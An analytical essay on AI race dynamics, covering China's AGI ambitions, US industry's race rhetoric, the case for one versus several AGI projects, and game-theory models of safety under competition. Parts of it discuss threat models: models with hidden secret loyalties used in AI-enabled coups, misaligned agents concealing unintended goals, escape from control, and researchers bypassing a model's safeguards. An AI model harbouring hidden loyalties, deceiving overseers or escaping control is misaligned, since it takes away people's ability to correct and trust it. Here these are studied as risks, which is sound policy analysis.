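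Many Chinese researchers nevertheless expect self-improvement to differ from the American version, in which the whole cycle runs in software, as fast as the computers allow. Qian finds that Chinese scientists more often imagine a cycle that involves the physical world. A model learns to predict what will happen around it, acts through a robot, observes the result and adjusts. Zhang Bo, a veteran AI scientist at Tsinghua University, describes three stages, in which language models interact with people, then software agents interact with virtual worlds, and finally robots interact with the real one.

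Robots take time to build and move, so this cycle would be much slower. It also suits China, which has many factories and few advanced chips. Qian suspects that the shortage of chips helped make the theory attractive, and that American confidence in software has similar causes. China's robots may arrive too late to matter if the American theory is right, but if the Chinese theory is right, the United States could have far more compute and still lack data that only machines in the physical world can collect.

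The physical theory also makes it harder to distinguish adopting AI from pursuing AGI. *Wuhan's AI Development*, from CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes developers in Wuhan who expect data from all human activity to help bring about AGI. They see using AI in the city as part of how it develops. An official might approve such a program to modernize local industry while the scientists running it hope it will lead to AGI. Qian describes similar behavior at state-backed laboratories, which present their AGI research in the language of AI Plus.

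Some Chinese laboratories are also doing what American ones would call early self-improvement, without using the term. The state-supported Shanghai Innovation Institute said in September 2025 that its system fed records of its own work back into its training and found more than 100 new neural network designs in two days. MiniMax, which its Chinese peers regard as purely commercial, said in February 2026 that AI was writing 80 percent of its new code. Neither announcement used the terms "AGI" or "recursive self-improvement", so a search for those terms would miss both. Both claims come from the developers, and a large number of designs or a high share of AI-written code does not show that the next model was better or arrived sooner.

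### How American firms have used the race

Researchers disagree about whether China is racing, but American companies have told Washington for years that it is. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, Shakeel Hashim, Coleman Snell and a fourth author have studied how the technology industry uses this claim, and the fourth author describes their then-forthcoming paper in Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*. The paper traces the claim from 2017 onward, matching what executives said in congressional hearings, newspaper advertisements, essays and white papers with what their companies wanted at the time.

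American fears began when the Chinese government announced in 2017 that it wanted to lead the world in AI by 2030. The next year Mark Zuckerberg, testifying to the Senate about Facebook's handling of personal data, warned that restricting American work on technologies such as facial recognition would let Chinese competitors get ahead. Defense contractors also cited Chinese competition to argue for more military spending on AI. Scale AI's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, told a House subcommittee that China was spending three times as much as the United States, and in 2022 his company received a $249 million contract with the Department of Defense.

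The race was at first about AI in general, and became a race to AGI under President Biden, after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Some officials came to believe that AGI was close, would arrive suddenly, and would give whoever had it first permanent dominance. The administration restricted chip exports to hold China back. President Trump kept the idea of a race but used it to argue for less regulation at home.

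In March 2025, when the White House asked for advice on an AI plan, OpenAI warned of a Chinese Communist Party "determined to overtake us by 2030". Google wrote that policy decisions would determine the outcome of a global competition. Abiri, who quotes both submissions, uses the term "Regulation Sacrifice" for the belief that a country must give up safety rules to stay ahead. He argues that giving up the rules fails even if the race is real, because a rival soon catches up and both countries are left without them. His argument is weaker if a lead of a few months could matter a great deal, as someone who expects an intelligence explosion would say.

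Companies repeatedly used China to argue for things that benefited them, but this history can't show that the argument changed policy. A government already worried about China might have bought the same software and restricted the same chips anyway. The examples also leave out executives who lobbied without mentioning the race. A fuller test would take all the companies' submissions over several years and compare how officials responded to those with and without the argument.

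Transformer, which published this account of the study, has interests too. Hashim is its editor, and its main funder also paid for work at RAND and CSET, two of the organizations that the article says appear to have shaped Biden's policy. Transformer discloses the funding, and the article criticizes groups with the same funder, so the funding hasn't obviously softened its criticism.

A claim can be true even if an executive profits from it. Transformer grants that some people who warn about China believe what they say. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in September 2026 that a Chinese lead in AI would "pose grave danger" to the world, while his company was preparing to sell shares to the public. The timing is a reason to check his evidence, but it doesn't affect how good Chinese models are.

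The American government also plays a smaller role in the AI race than Trump's claim that the United States is ahead of China and will stay there might suggest. The government sets limits on China and on American companies, but the companies decide most of what to build. According to Segal, Washington put only about $3.3 billion into AI research outside defense in the 2025 fiscal year, while private investment exceeded $109 billion in 2024.

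### Whether a rival's aims matter

Many people who favor racing would say that China's intentions don't matter, because a model built to run Chinese factories could also help China's army plan operations or its hackers break into American networks. Chan notes that Chinese military and security agencies have long wanted AI for attack as well as defense. The same is true of self-improvement, since a company that automates its programming to save money could set off an intelligence explosion just as easily as one that was trying to.

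Plans can also be secret. CSET's *China's Cognitive AI Research* warned that the United States and its allies lacked the means to follow Chinese work on AGI in enough detail. The paper was arguing for a permanent monitoring program, and its evidence is older than the current models. But secrecy has probably become easier as more of the important work happens inside companies. Even so, the largest projects would be hard to hide. China has so few advanced chips that a crash program would probably have to take them from firms such as Alibaba and Moonshot, whose customers would notice.

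Government plans can change quickly. When Anthropic announced Mythos, Beijing reacted with alarm and pushed Chinese companies to match it, and within months one said it had. An American breakthrough closer to AGI might have the same effect on a much larger scale, so the fact that a government is only curious about AGI today offers limited reassurance about the next few years.

Intentions still matter for deciding what to do. If China is already racing as fast as it can, American restraint would gain nothing unless China agreed to match it. If China is mostly concerned with using AI in factories and hospitals, the United States has more time, and a loud American push for AGI could persuade Beijing to start the race Washington fears. Benchmarks can't distinguish these two situations, because a Chinese model four months behind would get the same score in both. Policy documents might, but only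 if officials meant what they wrote and control what the laboratories do. China's allocation of its scarce chips would be better evidence. If the government moved a large share of them from serving customers to training a single model, that would be a much clearer sign of a race than a plan that mentions AGI.

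## The argument for several AGI projects instead of one

In November 2024, the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress on China, recommended that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race to and acquire AGI. This was the first of ten key recommendations in its *2024 Report to Congress* (2024), and all 12 commissioners approved the report. They defined AGI as AI that matches or beats people in every cognitive domain and surpasses the sharpest human minds at every task, which is closer to superintelligence than most definitions.

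The commissioners' main reason was the advantage of being first. A country that leads in key technologies "will tip the balance of power in its favor", according to *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), the chapter behind the recommendation. The United States had the best AI models at the time, and China was advancing quickly. But the chapter's key findings on AI, which cover chips, cloud computing, models and data, don't mention a Chinese AGI project. It is still doubtful whether Beijing has one.

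Several companies could take part in the Commission's "Manhattan Project" at once without merging, though the name suggests a single organization. The Commission wanted the government to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data center companies. It also wanted the secretary of defense to give AI equipment a "DX" rating, which would put the program's orders ahead of other customers'. The rating might still push toward a single project, because a company without a contract would have to wait longer for its chips.

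Supporters of a centralized project hope it would end the race among Western companies, combine enough compute to stay well ahead of China, and be easier to protect from spies. Some also think centralization is inevitable, so it is better to start early and do it well. Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine these arguments in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), a rough research note. Their best guess, weakly held, is that centralization would do more harm than good because it would concentrate power, and they think nobody should be confident that centralizing is a good idea.

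### Racing among Western developers

If the West had a single project, its managers wouldn't worry about an American competitor releasing a model first, so they would have less reason to cut a safety test short. They could also pause more easily between roughly human-level AI and superintelligence, when Hadshar and Davidson think safety work would be particularly valuable.

They expect this benefit to be smaller than it looks, though. Teams inside one project might still race each other, and the government could set safety rules for several companies without merging them. Competition can also make companies more careful. A company may look for faults in a rival's model, publish safety research to seem more responsible, or build a safer product because customers want one.

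The dispute over Fable 5 in June 2026 was partly an example of this. Amazon's researchers found a way around the model's safeguards, and Anthropic then tested rival models. Anthropic had an obvious commercial reason to run those tests, but the public learned things about several models that their developers might not have volunteered.

Customer demand is a weaker safeguard because it works only if customers can tell which product is safer. A business will notice if an AI agent deletes its files, but probably not if the agent behaves well for now while having goals its developer didn't intend. So competition for customers should help most with fixing everyday faults and least with preventing a loss of control.

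### Racing with China

Pooling the West's compute should speed up its development of AGI and lengthen its lead over China. The longer lead could make the race less dangerous. Suppose the United States is six months ahead and needs eight months of safety work before it can build superintelligence responsibly. China would overtake it before the work was finished. If pooling compute stretched the lead to ten months, the United States could finish the work and still be two months ahead.

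But China might pool its own compute in response. If it won back four months, the American lead would be six months again and both countries would be moving faster. China might also try to slow the American project down, for example by blockading Taiwan to cut off the project's supply of chips. And a longer lead reduces the danger only if the United States uses it to slow down later. A government that had merged its AI companies to beat China would find it politically hard to pause.

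Merging the American projects might not speed up development. Hadshar and Davidson expect a single project to be more bureaucratic and possibly less innovative. The Manhattan Project is poor evidence that merging would help, because hardly anyone in the West was building a bomb before it started, whereas several American companies are already spending enormous sums on AI. Bureaucracy would also slow safety research, and it wouldn't slow China, so slower progress might not give safety researchers the extra time that some supporters of centralization hope for.

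Hadshar and Davidson guess that, on balance, centralization would intensify the race with China. Beijing's reaction to Mythos gives this some support. After a single private firm announced the model, Beijing pushed Chinese companies to match it, and a national project would presumably alarm Beijing more. The guess would be wrong if China had too few chips to respond, or if the American projects merged unusually smoothly.

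### Power over a single project

Power is already very unequal but still fairly spread out. No country earns more than a quarter of the world's income, and no company earns as much as 1 percent, according to *Extreme power concentration*, a guide from the career-advice nonprofit 80,000 Hours. A lone AGI project could end up with a much larger share, and fewer outsiders would be able to restrain it.

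One reason to prefer several projects is that misconduct would be harder to catch if there were only one. Finding a serious fault in a frontier model takes technical expertise, and many of the people who have both the expertise and a motive to look work for competitors. If the projects merged, those people would work for the organization they might need to accuse.

A lone project could also keep its best systems to itself. A company with competitors has to sell good products quickly and cheaply or lose its customers. In November 2026, for example, OpenAI matched Anthropic's new prices within eight days. Hadshar and Davidson care about access because they expect future AI to give its users far more ability to shape their own lives, which would leave people without it badly disempowered. But competition doesn't guarantee access. Anthropic had several competitors in 2026, and EU institutions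 still waited months for Mythos.

A single project would probably also be closer to the government. The president can pay close attention to only a few companies. If there were just one AGI project, its leaders and the president's staff might work together so closely that neither could act as a check on the other.

In the worst case, a small group could use AI to take over a country. Forethought's *AI-enabled coups* considers AI that surpasses the best human experts in fields such as weapons development, strategy and hacking. It describes three dangers:

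- Leaders could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that are loyal to them alone. Coups often depend on people's willingness to take part, and these systems wouldn't refuse.
- Someone could build a secret loyalty into a model, meaning a hidden tendency to serve one person or group. The model might seem normal until it had a chance to help them.
- A few people could have exclusive access to the abilities most useful for seizing power.

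*AI-enabled coups* explains that exclusive access makes the other two dangers worse. A head of state could ask the AI how to get loyal systems into the army. A chief executive could use it to hide a loyalty so well that nobody with weaker AI could find it. If several projects had similarly capable AI, a competitor's model could help look for the hidden loyalty.

Forethought therefore recommends that governments buy AI for critical systems from several independent suppliers. But this may not be enough to prevent a coup. If three suppliers each ran a third of an army's systems, someone who secretly controlled one supplier's models would have a third of the army. Coups have succeeded with only a few battalions when other forces didn't intervene. Using several suppliers helps only if the rest of the army notices the coup and resists it.

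Competition could make a coup easier. A president planning to abuse AI could turn to whichever supplier imposed the fewest restrictions, as the Pentagon was able to do when it excluded Anthropic. A single project with firm principles could refuse, but it would probably be under so much government control that its principles wouldn't last.

A single project could also be designed to have less power. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting its right to earn money, lobby politicians or invest in the media, and making it disclose what its AI can do, but they don't think any existing plan is robust enough. A company that ignores its competitors loses money, but a lone project would obey its restrictions only as long as someone could enforce them. It might stop obeying them once it had a great deal of power.

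### Corruption and life at another's mercy

Cotton-Barratt (2024), in *AI, centralization, and the One Ring*, compares a lone AGI project to the ring in *The Lord of the Rings*, which lets its owner dominate everyone else and corrupts even well-meaning people. He argues that people and organizations behave well partly because others reward them when they do and punish them when they don't, and that enough power corrupts them by letting them ignore these incentives. Subordinates stop bringing bad news, and ruthless people compete to get into the organization.

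He also thinks a project strong enough to take over the world does something wrong even if it treats everyone kindly afterward. Everybody else would live at its mercy, much as a slave does under a kind master. This is a moral objection, so better safeguards wouldn't fully answer it. He thinks a large coalition of countries would be less objectionable, but only if their citizens really agreed to it, which would be hard to arrange during a fast intelligence explosion.

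If there were three projects instead of one, two of them could punish the third for acting badly. All three would also compete to sell their services, which would leave everyone else strong enough to demand evidence that the AI systems had no secret loyalties. Cotton-Barratt worries that the three might collude, and he describes his essay as deliberately one-sided.

A reader commenting on *AI, centralization, and the One Ring* raises the more basic objection that projects approaching superintelligence won't stay equal for long because the winner will take everything. This may be the most important disagreement in the debate. Competitors can restrain each other only while they have similar abilities. In an intelligence explosion, a lead of a few weeks might be decisive, and the number of projects at the start would hardly matter.

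Hadshar and Davidson think rules could prevent this. The government could make the leader sell cheap access to models nearly as good as its best one. It could also make the leader sell its competitors the weights of models trained with a tenth of the effective compute of its best model. Effective compute counts a better algorithm as if it were extra chips. If the effective compute of the leader's best model grew tenfold every year, competitors that bought the weights would be at most about a year behind.

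Such a rule would also give more organizations powerful model weights that thieves could steal. 80,000 Hours' *AI-enabled power grabs* recommends sharing capabilities among many groups as a check on power, but cautions that wide distribution has its own risks. The rule would need a government able to enforce it against the most powerful company in the world.

*Multipolar AI is Underrated*, an essay by a writer for the Foresight Institute, adds that an AI could deceive a single project more easily than a whole industry, because fewer people would be trying to break the project's systems. The project would also be a tempting target for thieves and saboteurs, and a rival country might attack before it could succeed. The essay also links concentrated government historically with totalitarianism and mass murder. This is weak evidence about world government, which nobody has tried, and the totalitarian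 states of the 20th century arose in a world with several great powers.

The essay proposes many specialized AI tools that work with people and with each other, which goes well beyond having a few competing AGI companies. The hope is that these tools could do most of what AGI would do without any single system being in charge. The essay's model is seL4, software at the core of some secure computers that keeps the parts of a system separate and gives each only the permissions it needs, so an attacker who breaks into one part can't easily reach the rest. The institute funds this kind of technology, so it has an interest in the idea. It is unclear whether specialized tools could keep up with a general system if someone built one.

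### Protecting the weights

A single project should find it easier to protect its model weights from thieves, who might remove the safeguards. It would have fewer security systems that could fail, more money to spend on them, and probably help from the government's best security experts.

A single national AGI project could be less secure than several companies. It would attract more determined spies, and they might start earlier, before it had finished building its defenses. It might also be larger, and so harder to guard. A project with 3,000 employees, for example, would give spies more people to bribe than three companies with 500 each. The government could also help several companies protect their model weights, or require them to do so.

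Several projects would still need much better security than it might seem. Suppose spies have a 15 percent chance of stealing a single project's weights. With three projects, they have to divide their efforts, and their chance of success against each falls to 6 percent. If the three attempts are independent, they have about a 17 percent chance of stealing at least one project's weights.

Hadshar and Davidson think the effect of centralization on AI theft would depend on the thief. Criminals and small states would find a single project harder to steal from, and many would fail. China would find it harder too, but it has more skill and money, and a national American project would give it a stronger motive to try. Centralization is therefore more likely to stop dangerous AI from spreading widely than to keep it from China.

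### When one failure is enough

People who want fewer projects sometimes compare building an AGI to drawing a ball from an urn. Most balls may be safe, but a few are disastrous, and each project draws its own. If a single bad draw could kill everyone, the danger would depend largely on the least careful company, however careful the others were.

This assumes that it is easier to cause a catastrophe with AI than to prevent one. In a critique of another writer's account of why humanity could survive a misaligned superintelligence, Aaron Scher expects superintelligence to produce a century's worth of technological progress in five years, including many very lethal inventions. He thinks AI systems on our side would fail to protect the world from at least one of them.

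One reply is that more projects also mean more attempts at making AI safe. A company that found a reliable method could share it, or at least prove to regulators that safety was achievable, and one that found strong evidence of danger could persuade the others to change their plans. But companies guard valuable discoveries, so relying on them to share is risky. Another reply is that a misaligned AI would do less harm if it had to contend with powerful, well-behaved ones than if it were the only advanced AI in the world.

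Simple arithmetic helps separate these arguments. Suppose each of four projects has a 5 percent chance of disaster, and the projects are independent, so one failure doesn't change the odds for the others. The chance that all four avoid disaster is 0.95⁴, or about 81.5 percent, which leaves about an 18.5 percent chance that at least one fails. The chance that all four fail is 0.05⁴, or one in 160,000.

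| Number of projects | Chance that at least one fails | Chance that all fail |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 5% |
| 2 | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| 4 | 18.5% | 0.0006% |

The middle column applies to dangers that a single failure can cause, such as a superintelligence that escapes and can't be stopped, or a stolen model that helps terrorists make a deadly virus. The last column applies when one sound project can rescue the situation, perhaps by detecting a secret loyalty in another company's AI or supplying a trustworthy AI to a government that needs one.

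Many dangers probably fall somewhere in between. If three sound projects could contain one bad one, but two sound projects couldn't contain two bad ones, disaster would require at least two of the four projects to fail. The chance of that is about 1.4 percent, which is lower than the 5 percent risk from a single project but much higher than the 0.0006 percent chance that all four fail.

Going from one project to two raises the first risk by 4.75 percentage points and lowers the second by the same amount. Going from two to four raises the first by nearly 9 more points but lowers the second by only a quarter of a point. If we cared equally about both risks, the second project would make no difference overall and the third and fourth would be harmful. This is an argument for two projects over, say, six, even for someone very worried about concentrated power. The argument leaves out the other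 benefits of competition, such as lower prices.

The 5 percent figure is invented, and the real risk might depend on the number of projects, since competitors affect each other's caution in ways that game theorists have modeled. If competition raised each project's risk to 8 percent, the chance of at least one disaster among four projects would be 28 percent. On the other hand, a lone project hurrying to beat China might have a 20 percent chance of disaster, which would make it more dangerous than four projects at 5 percent each.

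It is even more doubtful that the projects would fail independently. American developers use similar methods and chips, hire each other's employees and read the same research. They may all rely on a safety test that doesn't work. Suppose there is a 4 percent chance that all four projects share a fatal flaw, and that otherwise each has about a 1 percent chance of failing on its own. Each project's total risk is still about 5 percent, but the chance that at least one fails drops from 18.5 percent to about 8 percent, while the chance that all four fail rises from almost nothing to about 4 percent. Shared flaws therefore weaken both the case against having several projects and the case for it.

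The projects are especially unlikely to be independent if the danger comes from the government, because all the American developers answer to the same president. In June 2026 the government made Anthropic withdraw two models within hours and then got OpenAI to limit another. Having four companies might therefore protect the public much better from a rogue chief executive than from a rogue president.

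Hadshar and Davidson put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10 percent, which is lower than many people in their field put it. They admit that this affects their conclusion. Someone who thought the chance was 50 percent might accept a serious risk of dictatorship in return for even a modest reduction in the risk of losing control of AI.

### Whether a single project is inevitable

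This comparison matters only if more than one project is possible. Some people expect training to become so expensive that only one project can afford it. Hadshar and Davidson agree that rising costs will reduce the number of projects, but not necessarily to one. Suppose developing AGI costs each developer $100 billion and the systems bring in $250 billion in total. Two developers that split the revenue equally would each make a profit of $25 billion.

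The example is a little too favorable to competition, because two sellers would probably cut their prices and have less than $250 billion to share. Still, antitrust law discourages monopolies, and customers and investors have their own reasons to keep a second supplier in business.

Others expect the government to take over because AGI matters so much for national security. But governments control many military technologies through contracts with private firms, and the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission proposed contracts for its own AGI program.

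### Designs between one project and many

Hadshar and Davidson think that how well AGI development is run matters more than whether there is one project or several. They also point out that a government competent enough to run a single project well would probably be good at regulating several, and an incompetent one would be bad at both. It is therefore unfair to compare a well-run national project with a reckless race among companies, or well-regulated companies with a corrupt national project.

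One compromise is to have a single project train the most powerful models and many companies sell them. The project would do the initial training and the safety tests, and the law would forbid it to do anything else. Companies would adapt the models for particular uses and compete for customers. This would end the race among Western developers to train larger models, while customers would still have a choice of suppliers and fairly low prices.

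The choice would be less real than it looked, because every product would be built on the same model. If someone gave that model a secret loyalty, all the sellers might pass it on without knowing. The project's own staff would also have the newest model before anyone else. Cotton-Barratt worries about who would decide which companies got access and on what terms, since a project that could cut off any seller would have power over all of them. Developers also do a lot of important training after the initial stage, so the law would have to limit how much of it the sellers could do, and a loose limit could restart the race. This design deals with high prices fairly well but does much less to prevent a coup.

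Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* works out the details of another option, the democratic consortium described in *AGI and World Government*. The consortium's nine founders would be the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Germany, Japan and South Korea. The last four are important suppliers to the chip industry. The founders would hire one or more companies to develop AGI, and nobody in a member country could use more than 10^27 calculations to train a model without the project's approval.

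No government could run the finished model alone, because each founder would hold only part of the encrypted weights. Half of the computing power would be outside the United States, and the leaders of every founding country could shut down the data centers. Forethought concedes that the US government might reject the shutdown switches. A milder version would let each founder own some of the chips and destroy them if the others broke the agreement.

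The United States would have 52 percent of the votes and could decide ordinary matters alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model or what principles it should follow, would require two thirds of the votes and the consent of two thirds of the founders. The second condition is more important because the other eight founders would have only 15 percent of the shares between them. If every share carried a vote, the United States could reach two thirds of the votes with outside investors and ignore its founding partners. With the second condition, it would also need the consent of at least five of them. But the draft treaty at the end of the note includes only the first condition, so a government that copied the treaty would lose most of this protection.

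In an international project, partner governments could replace some of the scrutiny that competitors provide. They would have a strong motive to look for secret loyalties, since an AI loyal to the American president would threaten them directly, but they would need their own experts to detect such loyalties. The project would still create a monopoly, and countries outside it might start a rival. A Forethought paper describes an international project as the best feasible option, but its author has become less sure, partly because ordinary commercial incentives may be enough to solve alignment.

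The remaining option is to keep several projects and regulate them strictly. A public body could decide whether a company may train a significantly more capable model, and could require strong security and tests for secret loyalties. A regulator that can only refuse permission has much less power than a project that owns the AI, because it couldn't use the AI to write propaganda or plan a coup unless a company helped. Some critics would still call this centralization, because one body would decide who can build what.

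A regulator would have to understand the technology well enough to tell a necessary test from a useless one. If it chose badly, companies would spend their time on paperwork while the real dangers grew. Companies would also lobby the regulator for looser rules, citing competition from China. The regulator couldn't stop Chinese developers from going ahead, but neither could a single Western project.

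Regulating several projects is easier to reverse than merging them. If competition became too dangerous, the government could merge the companies later, though it might have very little time to do so once an intelligence explosion had begun. If it merged them now and regretted it, it would have to break up an organization that might already be more capable than the government.

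## Mathematical models of how competition affects safety

Suppose four AGI projects each have a 5 percent risk of causing a disaster. A fifth project would add its own risk and might also make the other four less careful. Game theorists study this second effect with models of a race in which competing developers each choose between caution and speed.

### A race decided by capability and caution

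Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, published a simple model that later researchers still build on. Several teams compete to build the first powerful AI, and three quantities describe each of them:

- Capability is how good the team is at building AI. It is random, with every value between zero and some maximum equally likely.
- The safety level, which the team chooses, runs from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety).
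- Enmity is how much the team minds a rival's success, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (as much as a disaster). All teams have the same enmity.

A team's score is its capability minus its safety level, and the team with the highest score builds its AI first. A team with capability 0.7 and safety 0.2 scores 0.5, so it beats a more capable team with capability 0.9 and safety 0.6, which scores 0.3. The winner's safety level is also the probability that its AI succeeds rather than causing a disaster. Each team gets 1 if its own AI succeeds, 1 minus its enmity if a rival's AI succeeds, and 0 if there is a disaster.

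Armstrong and colleagues look for the Nash equilibrium, where no team could do better by changing only its own safety level. The easiest case to follow is the one in which everyone knows everyone's capability. Call the leader's safety level s, its lead in capability over the second team Δ, and enmity e. To overtake, the second team would have to set its own safety below s − Δ, so winning would be worth at most s − Δ to it. Staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. Overtaking therefore pays only if

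s − Δ > (1 − e)s, which simplifies to s > Δ/e.

The leader wants to be as safe as it can without tempting the second team to overtake. Its safety level is therefore Δ/e, or 1 if Δ/e is more than 1.

With a lead of 0.2 and enmity of 1, the leader's safety level is 0.2, so there is an 80 percent chance of disaster. Losing is as bad as a disaster for the second team, so it would give up every precaution to win, and the leader can keep only as much safety as its lead allows. If enmity is 0.5, the same lead gives a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the second team would have to cut its own safety below 0.2, which would also put its expected payoff below 0.2. If it stays behind, its expected payoff is 0.2, because there is a 40 percent chance of avoiding disaster and it values the leader's safe win half as much as its own.

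Adding teams makes the race more dangerous because it reduces the leading team's average lead over the second. If each team's capability is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to 1, the average gap between the top two of n teams is 1/(n + 1), which is a third for two teams and a sixth for five. At enmity 1, the leader's average safety equals this gap, so the risk of disaster is about 67 percent with two teams and 83 percent with five.

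The model assumes that teams cut corners only because of competition, so a lone team takes every precaution and the risk is zero. Adding a second team raises the risk to 67 percent, and the next three add only 17 points in total. But a real project without rivals might still be unsafe because it is careless, overconfident or under pressure from a president who wants results before an election.

Armstrong and colleagues suggest encouraging teams to merge and building trust between them. These remedies can conflict. Suppose five American companies and one Chinese developer are racing with enmity of 0.5, which gives a 72 percent risk of disaster. If the American companies merged, leaving two teams, the risk would fall to 42 percent at the same enmity. But if the merger turned a commercial contest into a national one and raised enmity to 1, the risk would fall only to 67 percent. The merged project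 might also have a larger lead, which would make it safer, but the model leaves this out.

### When more information raises the danger

Armstrong and colleagues also consider teams that know only their own capability, and teams that don't know even that. In the second case, all teams choose the same safety level, s, and each has a 1/n chance of winning. If the maximum capability is µ, cutting safety by a tiny amount raises a team's chance of winning by that amount divided by µ. Winning instead of losing is worth s × e, so the team gains se/µ per unit of safety it gives up. Its expected loss per unit is 1/n, because the added risk of disaster matters only if it would have won anyway. The gain and loss are equal when s = µ/(en), again up to a maximum of 1.

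The table gives the risk of disaster from their formulas when capabilities run from 0 to 1.

| Enmity | Teams | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 1 | 5 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 0.5 | 2 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 0.5 | 5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Ignorance is never worse than the alternatives. A team that learns its capability is low has a reason to gamble, while a team that doesn't know where it stands chooses a middling level of caution. (*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports a similar tendency to gamble among human players who were behind.)

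Whether it is safer for teams to know their rivals' capabilities as well as their own depends on enmity and on how much capability matters compared with risk-taking. At enmity 0.5 in the table, it is safer. But it is less safe with two teams when enmity is 1 and capabilities run from 0 to 2, so that cutting corners gains a team relatively less. The risk is then zero if no team knows any capabilities, 33 percent if each knows only its own, and 42 percent if all capabilities are public. When teams know only their own capability, strong ones don't take risks, so a risky winner is possible only if every team is weak. When capabilities are public, even a very strong leader takes risks if another team is close behind.

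For the same reason, extra teams can occasionally make the race safer. Going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 4.7 to 4.0 percent when teams know only their own capability, enmity is 0.5, and capabilities range from 0 to 4. This happens because the best of five teams is less likely to be weak than the best of two. Of the three information conditions, adding teams can help only in the one where teams know just their own capability, and only if capability matters much more than risk-taking.

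Treating developers as ignorant of their own capability was reasonable in 2013, because nobody knew how hard AI was to build. Today they can compare released models on public rankings, but not the models their rivals are still training, so their situation probably falls between the last two columns. Armstrong and colleagues point out that even where secrecy would reduce the risk, it makes trust and agreements harder.

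### Races with many rounds

A company repeatedly decides how cautious to be. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race with many rounds, in which developers can either follow safety precautions or ignore them. Following them costs money and slows development, while ignoring them risks a disaster that wipes out the developer's gains. Developers earn some income from the market every round, and whoever finishes first gets a large prize.

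Han and colleagues simulate a population of 100 developers who tend to copy whoever is doing better instead of calculating an equilibrium. Some always follow the precautions, some never do, and some start out careful and then copy their rival's last move. The simulation shows which of these behaviors becomes common.

The longer the race, the less the prize matters relative to income from the market. In one example, the prize is worth 10,000 and the market pays 4 a round. If the race lasts 100 rounds, the prize averages 100 a round, far more than the market income, but over a million rounds it averages only 0.01 a round and hardly matters.

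In the short race, suppose that ignoring safety makes a developer 1.5 times as fast. Two careful developers finish together and share the prize. If both ignore safety, they still share it, and they get it 1.5 times as fast unless there is a disaster, which has probability p. They are then better off than two careful developers if 1.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which means p must be below about 33 percent.

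Which strategy developers adopt depends on how each one fares against both careful and reckless rivals. A careful developer gets half the prize against another careful one and nothing against a reckless one. A reckless developer gets the whole prize against a careful rival and half against a reckless one. Added across both kinds of rival, that is three times what the careful developer gets, and the reckless developer gets it 1.5 times as fast. Recklessness therefore spreads as long as 4.5 × (1 − p) is greater than 1, which is true when p is below about 78 percent.

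| Risk of disaster from ignoring safety | Better for the developers as a group | What most of them do |
|---|---|---|
| Below 33% | Ignore safety | Ignore safety |
| 33% to 78% | Follow safety | Ignore safety |
| Above 78% | Follow safety | Follow safety |

With five developers racing instead of two, the middle range extends from 33 to 94 percent. The lower limit stays the same, but the chance that at least one developer will ignore safety and win increases.

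Han and colleagues conclude that regulation helps only in the middle range. Above it, developers are already careful. Below it, regulation would do harm, because the benefits lost by slowing developers down would outweigh the disasters avoided.

In a long race, regulators can make the opposite mistake. Suppose nobody checks for safety violations. Two careful developers each earn 1 a round after paying 1 for safety, while two reckless ones each earn 2 if they avoid disaster. The reckless pair therefore earns more on average when the risk of disaster is below 50 percent. But developers who copy their rival's last move can drive out reckless ones once the risk is above 25 percent. Between 25 and 50 percent, the group ends up too careful by this measure, and Han and colleagues would encourage more risk-taking.

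These conclusions depend on what counts as a disaster. In the main model, a reckless developer that has a disaster loses its own winnings, and welfare is the developers' average payoff. A 30 percent chance of losing the prize may be acceptable for a company testing a new product, but would be an outrageous risk to take with other people's lives. Han and colleagues also try a version in which the disaster harms careful competitors, and the limits for the short race don't change, mainly because a careful developer racing a reckless one has little to lose. Neither version counts harm to people outside the race. So this case against regulation applies to failures whose harm falls on developers, and hardly at all to the loss of control of a superintelligence.

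*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (2021) proposes a way to avoid harmful rules. Developers could choose whether to sign a binding safety agreement, and only signatories who broke it would be penalized. This led to good outcomes in every version of the short race. However, how welfare is measured still matters, because a developer who declines to sign may be the one whose AI endangers everyone else.

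Developers also differ in how many others they compete with and influence. *Artificial Intelligence Development Races in Heterogeneous Settings* (Cimpeanu, Santos and colleagues, 2020) models the same race on networks. On a grid where everyone has the same number of neighbors, almost nothing changes. But if a few developers have many connections and most have few, unsafe behavior becomes much less common in both short and long races. A regulator might therefore need to influence only the well-connected minority. However, the simulated populations had 100 to 1,024 members, so it is doubtful that the result applies to the handful of companies that train frontier models.

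### Dividing resources among more firms

In Armstrong and colleagues' model, teams have a capability but no budget. Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026), in *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, model firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. Speed makes a firm more likely to reach AGI first, while safety makes AGI less likely to be catastrophic but delays it.

Their main result is that fragmentation, or splitting the same total resources among more firms, shifts resources from safety to speed across the whole industry, so AGI comes sooner and is more dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that three firms have 100 researchers each and each assign 40 to safety, for a total of 120. If the same 300 researchers were split among six firms of 50, each firm might spare only 12 for safety, for a total of 72.

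This is a stronger argument for fewer projects than the argument that each project might fail, because it would hold even if only the winner's AI could cause a disaster. It also means that breaking up a large AI company could increase the danger even if no new researchers entered the field.

The model also has a critical number of firms, above which a firm's expected value from reaching AGI changes from positive to negative. Firms race even when there are more than this number. Dziuda explained in an article by UChicago Harris (2026), her university's public policy school, that a firm would suffer from a catastrophe whether or not it had stayed in the race, so it may as well try to win.

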